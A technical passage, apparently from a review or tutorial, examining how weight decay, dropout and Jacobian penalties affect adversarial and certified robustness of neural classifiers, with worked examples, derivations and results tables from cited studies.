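A training point's influence on the classifier is measured by the size of the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin $m$, which is $1/(1+e^{m})$. Suppose two correctly classified points lie at distances 0.1 and 1 from the decision boundary. If the weight vector has length 10, their margins are 1 and 10 and their influences are 0.27 and 0.00005, so the nearer point has almost 6,000 times as much influence. If the length is 1, the margins are 0.1 and 1 and the influences are 0.48 and 0.27, a ratio of less than two.

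The few points nearest the boundary determine where it lies when decay is weak, but under strong decay nearly all the data contribute, and the boundary moves towards one that separates the average images of the two classes. Galloway and colleagues think this stops the classifier from fitting accidental details of the training images. In a deep network, the scale of the scores has the same effect because it makes the softmax probabilities sharper or flatter.

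The argument shows that weight decay changes the boundary, but not that the new boundary is farther from every input. A boundary that suits the class averages can still pass close to an unusual image or misclassify it.

Galloway and colleagues' simplest experiment uses logistic regression to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported 1.6% error on clean images and 99% error when every pixel could change by 0.25. Galloway and colleagues added weight decay and set the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This reduced the error under attack to 59% but raised the clean error to 4%. Starting from random weights with a stronger penalty gave 64% error under attack at about the same clean error, so the special starting point explains little of the gain. Goodfellow and colleagues' sign-based attack is the worst case for a linear model,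 so the 41% accuracy under attack is the true robust accuracy, and an exact verifier would give the same figure.

For deep networks, they have only attack results. They trained a small four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, then attacked it with projected gradient descent, limiting the largest change to any pixel value. Weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy when this limit, the radius, was below 16/255. Beyond that, the network without decay did better, though its accuracy was already down to about 15%. A much larger network that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images was more accurate than both up to a radius of about 40/255, five times the radius usually tested.

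In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that a constraint during training does more than rescale the scores. They trained networks under several fixed Lipschitz constants and found that a constant of about 32 gave the best calibration, meaning the closest match between a network's stated confidence and how often it was right. When they instead multiplied the scores of a network with constant 1 after training, the best multiplier was about 1.85. If the constraint only set the scale, the two numbers would agree. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the much lower accuracy of the tightly constrained network.

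### Weights that the training data leave free

The rescaling objection assumes that all weights shrink in proportion. Weight decay often shrinks them unevenly, because the loss pushes back only on weights that it needs. Suppose that the margin is $2x_1+3x_2$ and that $x_2$ is zero in every training image. The second weight has no effect on the loss, so weight decay can shrink it to nothing. At $x_1=1$ the margin is 2 either way, but the Euclidean slope drops from 3.6 to 2 and the robust radius rises from 0.55 to 1. (Decay also shrinks the first weight a little, which by itself changes nothing here.)

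Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, study such free weights in linear regression. Natural images contain little energy at high spatial frequencies, and Ma and colleagues model this by giving the data no variation at all in some frequencies. Among models that fit the data perfectly, the expected worst-case loss under a change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ is

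$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 ,$$

so the model with the smallest weights is the most robust. Uniform shrinking is not free in this setting, because the regression targets fix the scale of the output.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, determines what happens to the free weights. Plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp give each weight its own step size. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified version of these optimisers that uses only the sign of each gradient. Its equal-sized steps on individual pixel weights add up to unwanted changes at the unused frequencies. In their three-dimensional example, the worst-case loss was about 15% higher than under gradient descent.

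They then trained image classifiers on seven datasets using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp, and compared the products of the layer norms. SGD gave the smallest product and the highest average accuracy under noise and attacks on all seven datasets. On MNIST, SGD gave a product of 3.80 and an average accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 5.75 and 65.6% for Adam, although their clean accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

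The product does not explain the size of these differences. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Adam's product was only 4% larger than SGD's, but its average accuracy was ten points lower. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, RMSProp had a smaller product than Adam and slightly lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues certified none of the networks, and they switched weight decay off in all these runs, so the results connect smaller weights with resistance to attacks but do not measure the effect of adding weight decay.

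### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which means that smaller weights do not necessarily give a smaller slope. During training, batch normalisation takes the values entering each unit, subtracts their mean over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Halving all the weights before this step also halves the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Weight decay can therefore make the sum of their squares arbitrarily small without changing the function.

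Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, asked why weight decay nevertheless improves clean accuracy in such networks. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so they looked at how fast the direction turns. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, and a step of a given length turns a vector of half the length twice as far. The effective learning rate is therefore about

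$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate and $\theta$ the layer's weights. Half the weight size means four times the effective rate. Higher rates add noise to training, and this noise can itself act as a regulariser.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation on ResNet32, a 32-layer convolutional network, with CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised clean accuracy under SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. Almost all the gain came from decaying layers with batch normalisation, where the penalty cannot restrict the function. They then trained without decay but rescaled the weights after every epoch to the norms recorded in a run with decay. This closed nearly all of the gap, and adding decay to the last layer, which has no batch normalisation, closed the rest. In these networks, weight decay works mainly by controlling the learning rate.

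A slope bound for a network with batch normalisation has to include the normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses stored means and standard deviations, so it is a fixed linear map that can be merged into the preceding weight matrix. The bound depends on the norm of this merged matrix, which does not shrink when the raw weights do. Decaying the last layer or the learned scales still affects the slope.

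Batch normalisation may also reduce robustness. When Ma and colleagues enabled it in their SGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.2%, but accuracy under attacks that changed each input value by at most 2/255 fell from 21.3% to 9.1%.

### L2 penalties and decoupled decay

An L2 penalty and the direct shrinking of weights are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam. Zhang and colleagues write both updates with a matrix $C$ that rescales the gradient. For an L2 penalty of strength $\beta$ the update is

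$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\, C^{-1}\left(\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)+\beta\theta\right),$$

and for decoupled decay it is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta-\eta\, C^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L(\theta).$$

In Adam, $C$ is roughly a diagonal matrix of each weight's typical gradient size. Adam divides the L2 penalty's shrinking term by that size too, so a weight with typical gradient 10 shrinks 100 times more slowly than an equal weight with typical gradient 0.1. AdamW, the decoupled version of Adam, shrinks both by the same fraction.

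Decoupled decay approximates a penalty on $\theta^\top C\,\theta$ rather than on the plain sum of squares, so it counts weights with large gradients more heavily. The same $\beta$ can therefore have very different effects in Adam and AdamW, and readers of a paper that reports only "weight decay 0.01" also need to know which optimizer it used. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, decoupled decay gave better clean accuracy than the L2 penalty wherever the two differed.

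The weighted penalty also leads to their link with the Jacobian. K-FAC is an optimiser that uses an approximation to the curvature of the loss as its matrix $C$. One version uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the network's scores. For a linear network without added constants, whose inputs have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations, Zhang and colleagues proved that

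$$\theta^\top C\,\theta = k\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2 ,$$

with $k$ the number of weight matrices. The proof has two steps. The left side equals $k$ times the average squared length of the output $Jx$. For inputs of this kind, the average squared length of $Jx$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Decoupled decay under K-FAC is then approximately a Jacobian penalty, even though nobody computes a Jacobian during training.

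None of this holds exactly for ReLU networks, but the measured Jacobians show the same trend. In VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, weight decay reduced the squared Jacobian norm from 564 to 142 under SGD and from 498 to 51 under K-FAC. In ResNet32, it reduced the norm from 2,765 to 1,074 under SGD and from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC. Ordinary weight decay therefore made both networks less sensitive to small input changes around the data, though the effect was much larger under K-FAC. Zhang and colleagues did not measure margins or attack the networks, so the rescaling objection applies in full to these numbers.

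Their third mechanism applies only to K-FAC. This optimiser adds a small constant to its curvature estimate for stability, and in layers with batch normalisation the constant outweighs the estimate if the weights grow large. Weight decay prevents this, so K-FAC still benefits from the curvature information.

### Weight decay and certified accuracy

Abuduweili and Liu report certificates at several strengths of weight decay. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with SGD and used interval bound propagation to certify them at a Euclidean radius of 1. They do not say which network they used to compare weight-decay strengths, but its results without decay almost exactly match those of their four-layer network with 128 units per layer. The last two rows below show shallower networks of the same width.

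| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| Four layers | 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| Four layers | 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| Four layers | 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |
| Three layers | none | 95.6% | 80.6% | 89.5 |
| Two layers | none | 94.2% | 86.4% | 76.0 |

The strongest weight decay raised certified accuracy by about 26 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Abuduweili and Liu attribute the gain to the smaller Lipschitz constant, but the shallower networks do not fit that explanation well. The two-layer network had nearly twice the Lipschitz constant of the most strongly decayed four-layer network, yet its clean and certified accuracy were slightly higher. The three-layer network had about the same constant as the four-layer network with decay 0.001,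 but its certified accuracy was 13 points higher. Interval bounds lose precision at every layer, so part of the gain from weight decay probably comes from tighter bounds. Without margins or a second verifier, we cannot tell how much of the gain is added robustness.

The certified accuracies also look high for ordinary training. The margin between two scores can change at up to $\sqrt2$ times the network's Lipschitz constant, because the scores can move in opposite directions. Certifying a radius of 1 from a constant of 40.1 alone would take a margin of about 57. At a margin of only 10, the softmax probability of the correct class is already 22,000 times that of its rival, so a larger margin would barely reduce the training loss. The convolutional network that Ma and colleagues trained with SGD kept only 66% accuracy under attack at a nominal Euclidean radius of 1. A difference in pixel scale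 could explain the discrepancy, since a radius of 1 after the usual MNIST normalisation is only about 0.31 on raw pixels. The trend within the table is more useful than the levels, but it rests on one small network with no reported repeats.

### Strict caps and transformers

Under SGD or AdamW, weight decay sets no fixed limit on a layer's norm, because large gradients can outweigh the shrinking. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, explain how this changes with Muon, an optimiser whose update to each weight matrix has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate. If a layer's norm is at most $1/\lambda$ before a step with decay strength $\lambda$, then afterwards it is at most

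$$(1-\lambda\eta)\,\frac1\lambda+\eta=\frac1\lambda .$$

The layer can never exceed the cap. But with $\lambda=0.1$ the cap is 10 per layer, which allows a product of a million over six layers. Even a strict cap on each layer can therefore give a useless bound for the whole network.

Weight decay is also an inefficient way to lower that product. It shrinks all the directions in which a layer stretches its input by the same fraction, although only the largest stretch counts towards the spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues therefore developed methods that reduce only the large ones. They compared one of these, with Muon, against ordinary weight decay with AdamW on CIFAR-10. Two fully connected networks reached the same clean accuracy of about 45%, but the bound was 15.2 for the first and 7,618.8 for the second. The first also kept more of its accuracy under strong Euclidean attacks. Both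 the optimiser and the constraint changed between the two networks, so the comparison does not separate their effects. (The bounds use a norm that adjusts for the number of inputs and outputs, so they are not directly comparable with Euclidean constants.)

For transformers, the networks behind current language models, small weights alone cannot guarantee a Lipschitz bound. Their standard self-attention step, which lets each part of the input draw on the others, has no global Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues modified the attention and the connections between layers to obtain a bound. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. When they relaxed the constraint until the accuracy matched the baseline's, the bound rose to $10^{264}$.

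That figure is almost no guide to how the network behaves on real text. On one large batch, the constrained network's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Even with these much smaller values, its bound could not certify anything.

The alternative is to design the network with a fixed, small Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, explains that once the constant is known, a certificate takes a single run of the network. With weight decay, the constant still has to be computed after training, and for a deep network the quick method is to multiply the layer norms, which gives a loose upper bound.

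## Using dropout: what it penalises, and which network is verified

A verifier normally checks the network with dropout switched off, so dropout can affect a certificate only through the trained weights. During training, dropout acts as an implicit penalty, which has an exact formula in simple cases. The penalty acts on hidden activations and the weights that follow them, so it does not directly limit how sharply the output changes with the input.

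### The training network and the test network

At each training step, dropout randomly chooses which hidden units to keep; this choice is called a mask. The optimiser then updates the weights using the loss of the thinned network that remains. The next example gets a new mask, but all the thinned networks share one set of weights.

Srivastava and colleagues multiply the outgoing weights by the keep probability at test time, instead of dividing the kept units by $1-p$ during training. (Their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so their 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2 here.) This gives a single network with all its units and smaller weights, which they use to approximate the average prediction of the thinned networks. Under either convention, the test network is an ordinary deterministic ReLU network that a verifier can handle without special treatment. Under the older convention, the verifier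 must be given the scaled weights.

Some systems keep the masks on at test time, for example to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The answer at a single input is then random, so local robustness needs a new definition. The hand-worked network shows how much this matters. At the input $(1,\,0.5)$ its hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5. With $p=0.5$, a kept unit doubles, and the four possible masks are equally likely:

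| Units kept | Scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| Only $h_1$ | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Only $h_2$ | 0 and 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The deterministic network is robust up to a radius of 0.5. The random network gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time and a tie another quarter on the unperturbed input, so it is false that the class stays the same under every mask, even at radius zero.

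One could instead claim that the correct class wins with at least a stated probability. An exact proof would have to cover every mask, and 100 hidden units have $2^{100}$ masks, so in practice the claim would be statistical. One could also make a claim about the average score over all masks. In the hand-worked network, the average margin is 1, the same as the deterministic margin, because only a linear layer follows the dropped units. If another ReLU layer follows, the average of the ReLU's outputs generally differs from its output at the average input, so a certificate for the deterministic network does not cover the average either.

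A workable compromise is to choose $k$ masks in advance and average the outputs of the $k$ thinned networks. The average is a fixed function that a verifier can analyse, but it has up to $k$ times as many units.

### The hidden penalty on the output layer

Suppose a network's output is $\sum_k u_k h_k$, the target is $t$, and the loss is the squared error. The random factor that dropout applies to each $h_k$, either 0 or $1/(1-p)$, has mean 1 and variance

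$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The average squared error of a random output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Since the masks of different units are independent, their variances add up, and the average loss over all masks is

$$\Big(t-\sum_k u_k h_k\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k u_k^2 h_k^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of the deterministic network. The second is the penalty, which training averages over the examples. *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result, also exact, for networks with one hidden layer and several outputs, with $u_k^2$ replaced by the sum of the squared weights leaving unit $k$.

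With the margin as the output, the penalty for the hand-worked network at $p=0.5$ is $1.5^2+0.5^2=2.5$, which is also the variance of the four margins in the table. The plain sum of squares of the output weights is 2, so dropout penalises the weight of the active unit more than this sum does, and the other weight less.

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) prints it with a square root, which would double the penalty at a rate of 0.2. Anyone coding the penalty directly should use the version without the root.

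Unlike weight decay, the dropout penalty does not depend on how a network divides its scale between layers. Doubling the first-layer weights of the hand-worked network and halving its output weights changes neither the function nor the dropout penalty. It does raise the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, from 6 to 16.5.

The penalty also favours redundancy. Replacing the second hidden unit with two identical copies, each with half the output weight, leaves the function unchanged but lowers the penalty from 2.5 to 2.375, because losing one copy now matters less. Arora and colleagues found this tendency in networks trained to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, where higher dropout rates made the hidden units' contributions to the output more equal. Redundancy can make verification harder. Beyond a radius of 0.25, the copied unit gives two unstable ReLUs instead of one. A good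 verifier may be able to use the fact that both copies must switch together, but near-copies in a trained network would be harder to exploit. We can't tell from the formula alone how large this effect is in practice.

### Why the penalty does not limit the slope

The output-layer penalty depends on the first layer only through the activations at the training inputs. Large first-layer weights can cancel there and still make the network steep. Change the first unit of the hand-worked network to

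$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-3.5x_1+10x_2).$$

At $(1,\,0.5)$ this unit still outputs 1.5, so the scores, the loss and the dropout penalty are unchanged. But the margin now changes as $-4.5x_1+11x_2$, so its slope in the largest-change norm rises from 2 to 15.5 and the robust radius falls from 0.5 to about 0.065.

A unit with such weights would probably have a large activation at some of the many inputs in a real training set, so the dropout penalty indirectly restricts the first layer. This restriction is not guaranteed in general. Arora and colleagues proved that for any number $C$ there is a set of inputs of length 1 and a one-unit network whose dropout penalty stays small while its weight vector is longer than $C$.

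They also identify a case in which the penalty does control the weights. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and vary equally in all directions without correlation, the expected sum $\sum_k u_k^2h_k^2$ is half the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights along the path. With $d$ hidden units, the squared Jacobian norm is at most $d$ times that path sum, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so a small penalty would limit the slope. Images do not satisfy these conditions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and raw pixel values are never negative.

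### Dropout on the inputs

Dropping input values instead of hidden units brings the penalty closer to the input slope. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the same derivation gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i x_i^2 w_i^2 .$$

In a linear model, the weight $w_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$. Input dropout therefore penalises squared input derivatives, as a Jacobian penalty does, but multiplies each one by the squared input value. A pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the penalty, even though the output may be very sensitive to it and an attacker can change it.

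In the earlier example, where the margin is $2x_1+3x_2$ and $x_2$ is zero in every training image, dropout on the inputs does not change the second weight. The Euclidean robust radius therefore stays at 0.55, whereas weight decay can raise it to 1.

On raw MNIST images, the penalty does not apply to the black background, where pixel values are zero. Normalisation extends it to black pixels, but still unevenly. On the scale that Hoffman and colleagues use, a black pixel has the value −0.42 and a white one 2.82, so the penalty weights a white pixel's squared derivative about 44 times as heavily as a black one's.

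Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extend the analysis to logistic regression. If $q$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,q(1-q)\sum_i x_i^2 w_i^2 .$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability $q$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. Dropout therefore penalises a large weight only lightly if its input is usually zero and the model's predictions are confident whenever the input is active. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with an active informative feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty.

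That tolerance is useful for tasks such as document classification, where a rare word can identify the topic, but it is a weakness against an attacker who can switch on the rare feature. For comparison, Wager and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of a linear regression gives exactly an L2 penalty, which treats all input derivatives alike.

### Deep networks

For deeper networks and the cross-entropy loss, the penalty has no equally simple exact formula. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, approximate it by expanding the loss around each hidden layer. The masks change the layer by random amounts with mean zero, so the first-order term averages out and the second-order term remains. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to hidden layer $i$, and $q$ the vector of predicted probabilities.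 With its constants included, the approximation is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\sum_k h_{i,k}^2\,\big[J_i^\top H J_i\big]_{kk},\qquad H=\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^\top .$$

The matrix $H$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. It gives most weight to classes with intermediate predicted probabilities. Wei and colleagues drop a further term that involves the network's curvature, which for a ReLU network is zero away from the kinks.

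Dropout therefore penalises Jacobians of the output with respect to the hidden layers. The input Jacobian is $J_1D_1W_1$, where $D_1$ marks the active units of the first layer. Dropout on hidden units acts on $J_1$ and on the activations, but again does not directly limit $W_1$.

With two classes, the approximation for the hand-worked network is $\tfrac12\,q(1-q)\times2.5$, or 0.246 at $p=0.5$. This is close to the true increase of 0.232, found by averaging the logistic loss over the four masks, but the approximation fails for very confident networks. If we multiply the output weights by ten, the formula gives 0.006 but the true increase is 2.67, because one of the four masks keeps only the rival class's unit, which makes the network confidently predict the wrong class. Scaling up the scores is therefore not enough to avoid the dropout penalty.

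Wei and colleagues also separated this penalty from the effect of the noise in the weight updates. Averaging the loss over several masks at each step leaves the expected objective the same but makes the updates less noisy. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, this made a recurrent language model worse. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
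|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 112.0 |
| Explicit penalty with all scores weighted equally | 108.8 |
| Explicit penalty with $H$ | 84.5 |
| Explicit penalty with $H$, plus matching noise | 73.0 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |

The row with equal weights is the closest to a plain Jacobian penalty on the hidden layers, and it was little better than the L2 penalty. Dropout's effectiveness for language modelling thus comes partly from the weighting by $H$ and partly from the noise. On a much larger text collection, reducing the noise no longer hurt a transformer. Agrawal and colleagues likewise replaced random masks in transformers with explicit penalties, and their best version reached 86.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 85.5% for the best version with random masks. Neither paper measured robustness.

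Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, use dropout to estimate a network's global Lipschitz constant. Random masks make the network use combinations of active units that no training image produces on its own, so the size of the updates to the first layer's biases gives information about the slope far from the training data. For a network that trains steadily with dropout, the estimate exceeds the true constant by at most a factor of the order of the logarithm of the number of units. The result needs strong assumptions, including that the training data together activate every path through the network that any input can activate. It does not show that dropout lowers the Lipschitz constant.

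### Separated classes and robust training

The most detailed evidence on dropout and attacks comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which investigates why robust networks lose clean accuracy. Others had argued that this trade-off might be inevitable, which would be plausible if images of different classes lay very close together. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the closest images with different labels in each of four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value.

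| Dataset | Closest test and training images | Closest pair in the training set | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. In every dataset the classes are more than two radii apart, so the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images do not overlap.

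From such a separation, Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Give each class the score

$$s_j(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class }j)$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. At an input of class $y$, the score $s_y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving a distance less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so $s_y$ stays the lowest. This is the familiar argument from margin and slope, with a margin of 2 and a slope of $1/r$ per score.

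The proof requires the distance to every possible member of a class, and a training set contains only some of them. Separation in a finite dataset is also weak evidence that training can find the classifier. When Yang and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, about four times the radius. Random labels cannot be predicted on new images, so separation alone does not make a robust classifier learnable. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images and reached at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. This shows that the architectures can represent a robust classifier, but not that they can learn one from training images alone.

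Yang and colleagues compared the slopes that different training methods produce. For each test image, they searched within the perturbation radius for the largest change in output per unit of input change, then averaged the results. The search can miss the true maximum, so a certificate cannot use the result. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an average slope of 426 and 0% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, gave a slope of 26 and 43.5% accuracy. TRADES, which penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, gave a slope of 13 and 48.6% accuracy at its strongest setting.

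Across methods, lower slopes mostly went with higher accuracy under attack, but there were exceptions. On CIFAR-10, penalising the gradient of the loss gave a slope of 28.5, close to that of adversarial training, but only 21.3% accuracy under attack. On MNIST, strengthening TRADES in a small network cut the slope from 9.7 to 2.9 but also lowered accuracy under attack from 96.6% to 93.7%. Margins might explain both cases, but Yang and colleagues did not report them.

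The robust methods also overfitted badly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images, 50 points more than on the test images. This gap was the reason for trying dropout, at a rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table below gives the results without and with dropout, in that order. Robust self-training (RST) minimises a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, and the number after TRADES is the strength of its penalty.

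| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Measured slope | Attacked gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.9 → 96.7 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 150 → 152 | 0.9 → 1.2 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.7 → 93.1 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 16.5 → 11.7 | 25.7 → 6.5 |
| SVHN, RST | 92.4 → 95.2 | 51.4 → 55.2 | 23.2 → 17.6 | 36.0 → 11.3 |
| SVHN, TRADES 3 | 91.9 → 94.1 | 54.4 → 62.4 | 10.2 → 5.0 | 33.3 → 7.9 |
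| SVHN, TRADES 6 | 91.8 → 93.5 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 5.2 → 3.3 | 23.9 → 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 426 → 384 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.5 → 85.2 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 26.2 → 31.6 | 49.9 → 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, RST | 83.9 → 85.5 | 41.8 → 40.2 | 23.8 → 34.5 | 43.5 → 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES 3 | 85.6 → 86.4 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 22.4 → 14.7 | 47.7 → 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES 6 | 84.5 → 84.7 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 42.7 → 26.5 |

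Adding dropout to ordinary training gave no protection, and accuracy under attack stayed near zero. When added to a robust training method, dropout raised clean accuracy in all eight cases and accuracy under attack in six. The best results came with TRADES, where dropout also lowered the slope on both datasets.

On CIFAR-10, dropout made the networks from adversarial training and RST steeper and slightly less accurate under attack. The paper states that dropout lowers the slope for all methods, but its own results contradict this. A smaller gap between training and test accuracy under attack does not always mean a more robust network. With RST on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by ten points because accuracy under attack fell from about 85% to 73% on the training images and only slightly on the test images.

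Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn. Attacked accuracies were usually one to five points lower, but the pattern was the same. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. They used no weight decay, so it is unclear whether dropout would help as much in a network that already has it. They also computed no certificates, and the gains may not carry over to certified accuracy, since Melis and colleagues' network had 72% attacked accuracy but almost no certified accuracy.

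A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how dropout affects certified accuracy, though one may exist. The closest recent work also tests robustness only with attacks. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, with one to five hidden layers. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 did not significantly change how often three gradient-based attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers consistently lowered the success rate, as did using ReLUs instead of two smoother activation functions.

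## Using a Jacobian penalty: the algorithm, its variants and its blind spot

A Jacobian penalty makes the class scores less sensitive to the input at the training examples, which usually makes the network harder to attack. It limits this sensitivity only at those points, but a robustness certificate requires a limit that holds throughout the perturbation region.

### From the class scores to the penalty

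Until a ReLU switches on or off, a change $\delta$ in the input changes the scores by exactly $J(x)\,\delta$. The correct class's lead over a rival then changes by the difference between their two rows of $J$, multiplied by $\delta$. That change is never larger than $\sqrt2\,\lVert J\rVert_F\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. As long as no unit switches, the class therefore stays the same for every $\delta$ shorter than

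$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F}.$$

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) justify the penalty with this ratio, since the cross-entropy loss raises the margin and the penalty lowers the norm. In the hand-worked network, the Jacobian has rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and norm 2, so the ratio is 0.35, while the exact Euclidean radius is 0.5.

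The idea goes back to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new examples. They penalised the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training must then differentiate twice, once to get this gradient and once to find how each weight affects it. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the Jacobian of the scores as a defence against attacks in 2014, but thought it would take too much computation and penalised each layer's Jacobian instead. In 2017, Sokolić and colleagues penalised the full Jacobian, using computation proportional to the number of classes, and Varga and colleagues removed that dependence with random projections. Hoffman and colleagues use the same method, analyse its error and test it against attacks.

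### The random-projection algorithm

Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of one number at a time. An exact Jacobian norm therefore takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Random projection replaces the separate scores with one random combination of them. If $v$ is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class, then

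$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert v^\top J\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The factor $C$ appears because each squared entry of $v$ averages $1/C$, while products of different entries average zero. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the class scores $f(x_n)$ for every input in the batch.
2. For each input, draw $C$ independent standard normal numbers and divide them by their Euclidean length. This gives the unit vector $v_n$.
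3. Add up $v_n\cdot f(x_n)$ over the batch and differentiate the total with respect to the inputs. One backward pass gives $v_n^\top J(x_n)$ for every input, provided that no input affects another's scores. (Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this condition.)
4. Square the length of each result, multiply by $C$ and average over the batch. To use several projections, repeat steps 2 to 4 and average.
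5. Multiply by $\lambda_{\mathrm{JR}}/2$, add the result to the ordinary loss and differentiate the sum with respect to the weights.

Hoffman and colleagues include the factor $C$ in their algorithm but omit it from the estimation formula in the text. For the same $\lambda_{\mathrm{JR}}$, code that follows the formula applies a penalty 10 times too weak on MNIST and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet.

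A small example shows how noisy a single projection is. Take a Jacobian with rows $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose true squared norm is 10. A random unit vector has the form $(\cos t, \sin t)$, and the estimate is

$$2\,(9\cos^2 t+\sin^2 t) = 2+16\cos^2 t .$$

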